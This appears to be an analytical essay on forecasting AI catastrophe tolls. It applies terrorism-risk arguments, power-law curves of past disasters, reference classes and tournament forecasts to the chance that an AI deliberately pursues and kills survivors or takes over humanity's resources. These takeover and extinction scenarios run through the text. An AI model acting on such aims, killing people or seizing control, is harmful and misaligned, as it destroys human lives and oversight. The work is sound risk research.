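A forecaster can use the historical record without first settling whether an AI would pursue survivors. They can base their expectations about self-limiting catastrophes on the record, and separately estimate the chance that an AI catastrophe would not limit itself. Terrorism analysts have argued over a similar division, because methods that work for earthquakes can be misleading when applied to an enemy who studies the defences.

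### Chance and intent in risk analysis

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, studied how best to divide a limited budget for protecting several sites. If chance decides which site suffers, as in an earthquake, the defender should concentrate the money on the sites where it does the most good. If an adversary picks the site, the defender should spread the money to reduce damage at the most vulnerable sites, since the adversary will strike there. Dividing the budget proportionally is common but isn't the best strategy in either case. These results assume that damage falls linearly as spending rises.

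After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security took up probabilistic risk assessment, a method that grew out of studies of nuclear reactor accidents. For terrorism, it multiplies three estimates:

risk = chance of an attack × chance that the attack succeeds × harm if it does

Ezell and colleagues defended the approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They called expected harm "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk, which leaves room for closer analysis. They argued that estimating the chance of an attack is not fundamentally different from estimating the chance of a storm, because a probability always expresses what the analyst knows.

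Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that a terrorist, unlike a storm, can react to the estimate. Suppose analysts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the ranking might assume that the defender is ready for the top two and that the bottom two would probably fail, and so choose the third. The two attacks ranked most likely then wouldn't happen. Another attacker might trust the analysts and attempt whatever they rank highest, so even a random ranking would come true.

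Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can also do research. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths at whichever is attacked to 200,000. Plan B looks better to the attacker, so under a standard analysis, the defender should protect B's target heavily.

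But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance of learning that it won't and switching to A. Light protection for both targets then saves 576,000 lives on average, against 540,000 for heavy protection of B. The same assumptions give these average death tolls:

| What the attacker can find out in advance | B protected heavily | Both protected lightly |
|---|---|---|
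| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work (choosing A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn has no single correct probability to use. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option with the least bad worst case, which here is to protect both targets. This leads to 60,000 extra deaths if the attacker knows nothing, but prevents 198,000 if the attacker knows everything.

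They also show how a record of past attacks can mislead. In an invented data set, type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%, so a defender would naturally strengthen defences against A. But elite attackers had nearly always chosen A, and ordinary attackers had made nearly all the type B attacks. Within each group, B worked about twice as often as A (91% against 50% for elite attackers, 10% against 5% for ordinary ones). Blocking A would push elite attackers towards B, which works better for them.

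The record of wars is limited as a guide to AI in much the same way. Most armies wanted territory or surrender, so the death tolls are poor evidence of how many people they could have killed if killing had been their only aim.

Forecasters can still give a probability for what an adversary will do. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, for example with decision trees, and object to estimates that leave this out. They recommend planning for the worst case, which suits someone who has to choose defences but does not produce the probability a forecaster has to give.

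### Tolls above the maximum without any intent

A future catastrophe could be worse than any so far, even if none ever involved intent. On Steinhardt's curve, tolls of at least *r* occur 0.02 × (1% / *r*) times a year. Extending the curve gives a rate of 0.0004 a year (once in 2,500 years) for tolls of at least 50%, and 0.0002 a year (once in 5,000 years) for a toll of 100%.

The absence of such events from written history is weak evidence against the curve. The curve predicts 0.0002 events a year with tolls between 50% and 100%, or 0.4 in two thousand years, so the chance of seeing none in that time is about 67%.

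Forecasters have two better reasons to think the curve is too high near 100%. First, the formula also gives a rate of 0.0001 a year for tolls of at least 200%, which are impossible. A forecaster who reads 0.0002 as the rate of extinction has to assume that each of these impossible events would instead kill exactly 100% of people. Second, the curve ignores self-limitation, which should matter most when few people are left.

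Humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years. At a constant extinction risk of 0.0002 a year, they would have been expected to last about 5,000 years, and their chance of lasting this long would be less than one in 100 quadrillion. Their survival doesn't prove that the risk was lower, though, because anyone able to check the record will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was high or low.

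That problem affects only complete extinctions. The curve predicts just as many death tolls between 50% and 100%, so there should also have been about 40 of those, and they would have left survivors. Researchers have proposed a few prehistoric collapses, including the contested one linked to Toba, but far fewer than 40. We can also check the curve against other species, whose extinctions we can observe. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies an extinction rate about 200 times lower than the curve's.

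These checks are an imperfect test of the curve, because Steinhardt fitted it to data from five centuries of cities, ocean shipping and mass armies, and small bands of hunter-gatherers faced different dangers. The curve could also be too low, because historians have probably missed some large events, and nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens did not exist for most of the period it covers. The largest toll since 1500 was 3.1%, so the data cannot show whether the frequency keeps falling at the same pace for larger tolls.

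Grilo later repeated his analysis of wars with data from 1400 to 2000, in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, and again answered "not on priors". The longer record still contains no death toll close to 100% of the population, so the answer depends on the choice of curve as much as before.

The 1/*r* curve seems a reasonable starting point for a toll somewhat above 27%, but it is probably much too high for extinction from natural causes.

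### Combining two kinds of catastrophe

Once a forecaster has some estimate for self-limiting events, a mixture model can add the possibility of directed pursuit. A mixture model divides events into kinds, estimates each kind separately and weights the results by how likely each kind is. Suppose that AI has caused a catastrophe that kills at least 1% of the world's people. Let *q* be the chance that the killing is directed. Let *s* be the chance that a self-limiting catastrophe exceeds the historical maximum, and *d* the chance that a directed one does. Then

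chance of exceeding the maximum = (1 − *q*) × *s* + *q* × *d*

On the 1/*r* curve, *s* is 1% / 27.2%, or 3.7%. A forecaster who believes that self-limitation produces a thin tail might prefer something like 0.1%. With *d* at 50%, purely as an illustration, the results are:

| Chance that the killing is directed (*q*) | If *s* is 3.7% | If *s* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 4.1% | 0.6% |
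| 10% | 8.3% | 5.1% |

With the thin tail, a *q* of only 1% multiplies the total by six, and directed killing accounts for more than four-fifths of it. So the forecasters who are most confident that epidemics and wars have a natural limit should care most about *q*. With the thick tail, *q* matters little at 1%, but at 10% directed killing accounts for 60% of the total. Directed killing accounts for half the total when *q* is about 0.2% with the thin tail and 7% with the thick one.

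*q* also matters more for larger tolls. On the 1/*r* curve, the chance that a self-limiting catastrophe kills at least 90% is 1.1%. An agent with a completion value has no reason to stop between 27% and 90%, so *d* might hardly fall. If it stays at 50%, the chance of a 90% toll is 1.6% when *q* is 1% and 6% when *q* is 10%.

The same arithmetic applies to a catastrophe already under way. Someone who began with a *q* of 10% and then saw the toll pass 27% should raise the chance that the killing is directed to 60% with the thick tail, or 98% with the thin one. Passing the historical maximum would therefore be a reason to expect many more deaths, whereas someone who believed in a ceiling would expect the killing to be nearly over.

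Strictly speaking, heat from an AI's factories fits neither of the two kinds. A forecaster can add a third term for such harm or count it under *q*, which then means the chance that the catastrophe doesn't limit itself. The choice can change *q* a lot, since Greenblatt, for one, attributes far more of the extinction risk to industry than to any wish to kill.

### Where a value for *q* could come from

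One objection is that the model replaces one uncertain number with another, since both *q* and *d* are guesses. Brown and Cox would distrust both, because they cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock for the claim that experts' probabilities for political events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses.

But a forecaster who leaves *q* out and applies the record of epidemics and wars directly to AI is still guessing its value, because this in effect sets *q* to zero. Even the weaker assumption that directed killing contributes less than a tenth of a percentage point requires *q* to be below 0.2%, and the forecaster would need a separate argument for that.

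Reference classes can supply part of one. Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), made an early attempt to collect them for superhuman AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that surpasses people. For each class of past events, the exercise estimates how often something comparable to human extinction followed. These are the results for the first fifty years after such an AI appears:

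| Reference class | Range of estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species faced with a newly capable species | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | nearly 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other suspected extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

A prior is a starting estimate that a forecaster adjusts for other evidence. The prior for AI causing human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. The simple average of the estimates is about 4%, while the geometric mean, which gives very small estimates more influence, is about 0.03%.

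The estimate depends heavily on a judgement about which species to count as intelligent. About half of the largest animal species died out soon after humans arrived, but Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other great apes. Averaging over all eight great ape species lowers the figure from 50% to about 6%, and averaging over 450 primate species lowers it to about 0.1%.

No invention has ever caused human extinction, which makes the risk from the next one hard to estimate. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical rule that starts with half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary escape. After *n* harmless inventions, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5 / (*n* + 1). That is about 6% after seven inventions and 0.6% after 80, so the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption and on how many inventions one counts as threatening.

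Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other with its own preferred comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a high or low forecast relies on. High estimates come mainly from what humans have done to other animals, and low ones from asteroids and similar threats. His reply seems right, and it also applies to the cap argument, which relies on epidemics, wars and famines.

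Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, and its priors are for extinction as a whole, not for *q*. Humans killed off many large animals without trying to kill every one, so that reference class includes both hunting and side effects. The history of conquest bears more directly on *q*.

The exercise produces much higher figures for control than for extinction. The prior for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control ranges from 5% to 60%, with an average of 16% to 26%. A forecaster can therefore think extinction is unlikely and still expect AI to take over a substantial share of those resources.

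### What the tournament forecasters expected

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the "base rate" argument quoted earlier, asked separately about catastrophe (a toll above 10%) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left). Dividing the second forecast by the first gives a rough idea of how often each group thought a catastrophe would go nearly all the way. The forecasts, as Hadshar reports them, are medians for 2100:

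| Cause and group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, domain experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely, but they evidently did not expect it to be like an epidemic. By their forecasts, an AI catastrophe, if it happened, would be about a hundred times as likely as a natural pandemic to end in extinction. Although some members wrote about base rates, the group as a whole did not treat the historical maximum as a cap.

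The mixture model converts these ratios into estimates of *q*. If a self-limiting catastrophe of this size has a 0.2% chance (the figure for natural pathogens) of ending in extinction, and one that doesn't limit itself has a 50% chance, then the superforecasters' 18% implies a *q* of about 35% and the experts' 25% implies about 50%. These estimates are crude because the ratio of two medians may not match any one forecaster's belief, the pathogen questions came from a separate survey, and a *d* above 50% would lower *q*. Still, a *q* of 10% looks conservative next to the 35% implied by the superforecasters, the more sceptical group.

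Teams justified low extinction forecasts mainly by pointing out that many people live in remote places. One team cited the two million inhabitants of the Sahara and about ten thousand people in uncontacted tribes. If everyone outside the Sahara died, an AI would still have to kill 399 of every 400 people there to bring the number of survivors below 5,000. Another team thought an AI would not hunt down isolated villagers in Papua New Guinea, just as it would not exterminate the world's raccoons, because neither would threaten it.

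This argument is strong for a pathogen, which cannot reach a tribe that nobody visits. For an agent, it combines two claims: that remote people would be hard to find, and that the agent would have little reason to make the effort. Search theory supports the first, and the second is an argument for a low *q*. The argument is much weaker against worldwide side effects. One team imagined an AI removing oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding, which would kill people in the Sahara without the AI having to find them. Others answered that an advanced AI could invent technologies that nobody has thought of, so the difficulty of searching today may be a poor guide.

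Doubts about whether advanced AI would arrive in time also kept the forecasts low. Among the superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median tournament forecast of AI causing extinction by 2100 had been 0.225%. When asked to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, they gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The experts' median for 2100 rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption, and their median for 2200 was 7%.

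Those doubts look mistaken in hindsight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by then. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

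The scores don't support the conclusion that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the institute found no significant link between a person's accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-range risks.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, hardly moved either side. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will check the forecast for decades. A smaller 2023 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together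 people who disagreed strongly. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

The institute's newest survey, from May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe but not extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years:

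| By | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The earlier forecasters badly underestimated AI progress, so the rapid column probably deserves more attention than it would have received in 2022. Some respondents doubted that a catastrophe would reach 10%, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first.

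If the tournament's ratios of 18% and 25% still held, a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 would imply about a 2% chance of extinction. The ratio for natural pathogens would imply a 0.02% chance. This hundredfold difference comes entirely from whether the forecaster expects an AI catastrophe to stop where a pandemic would.
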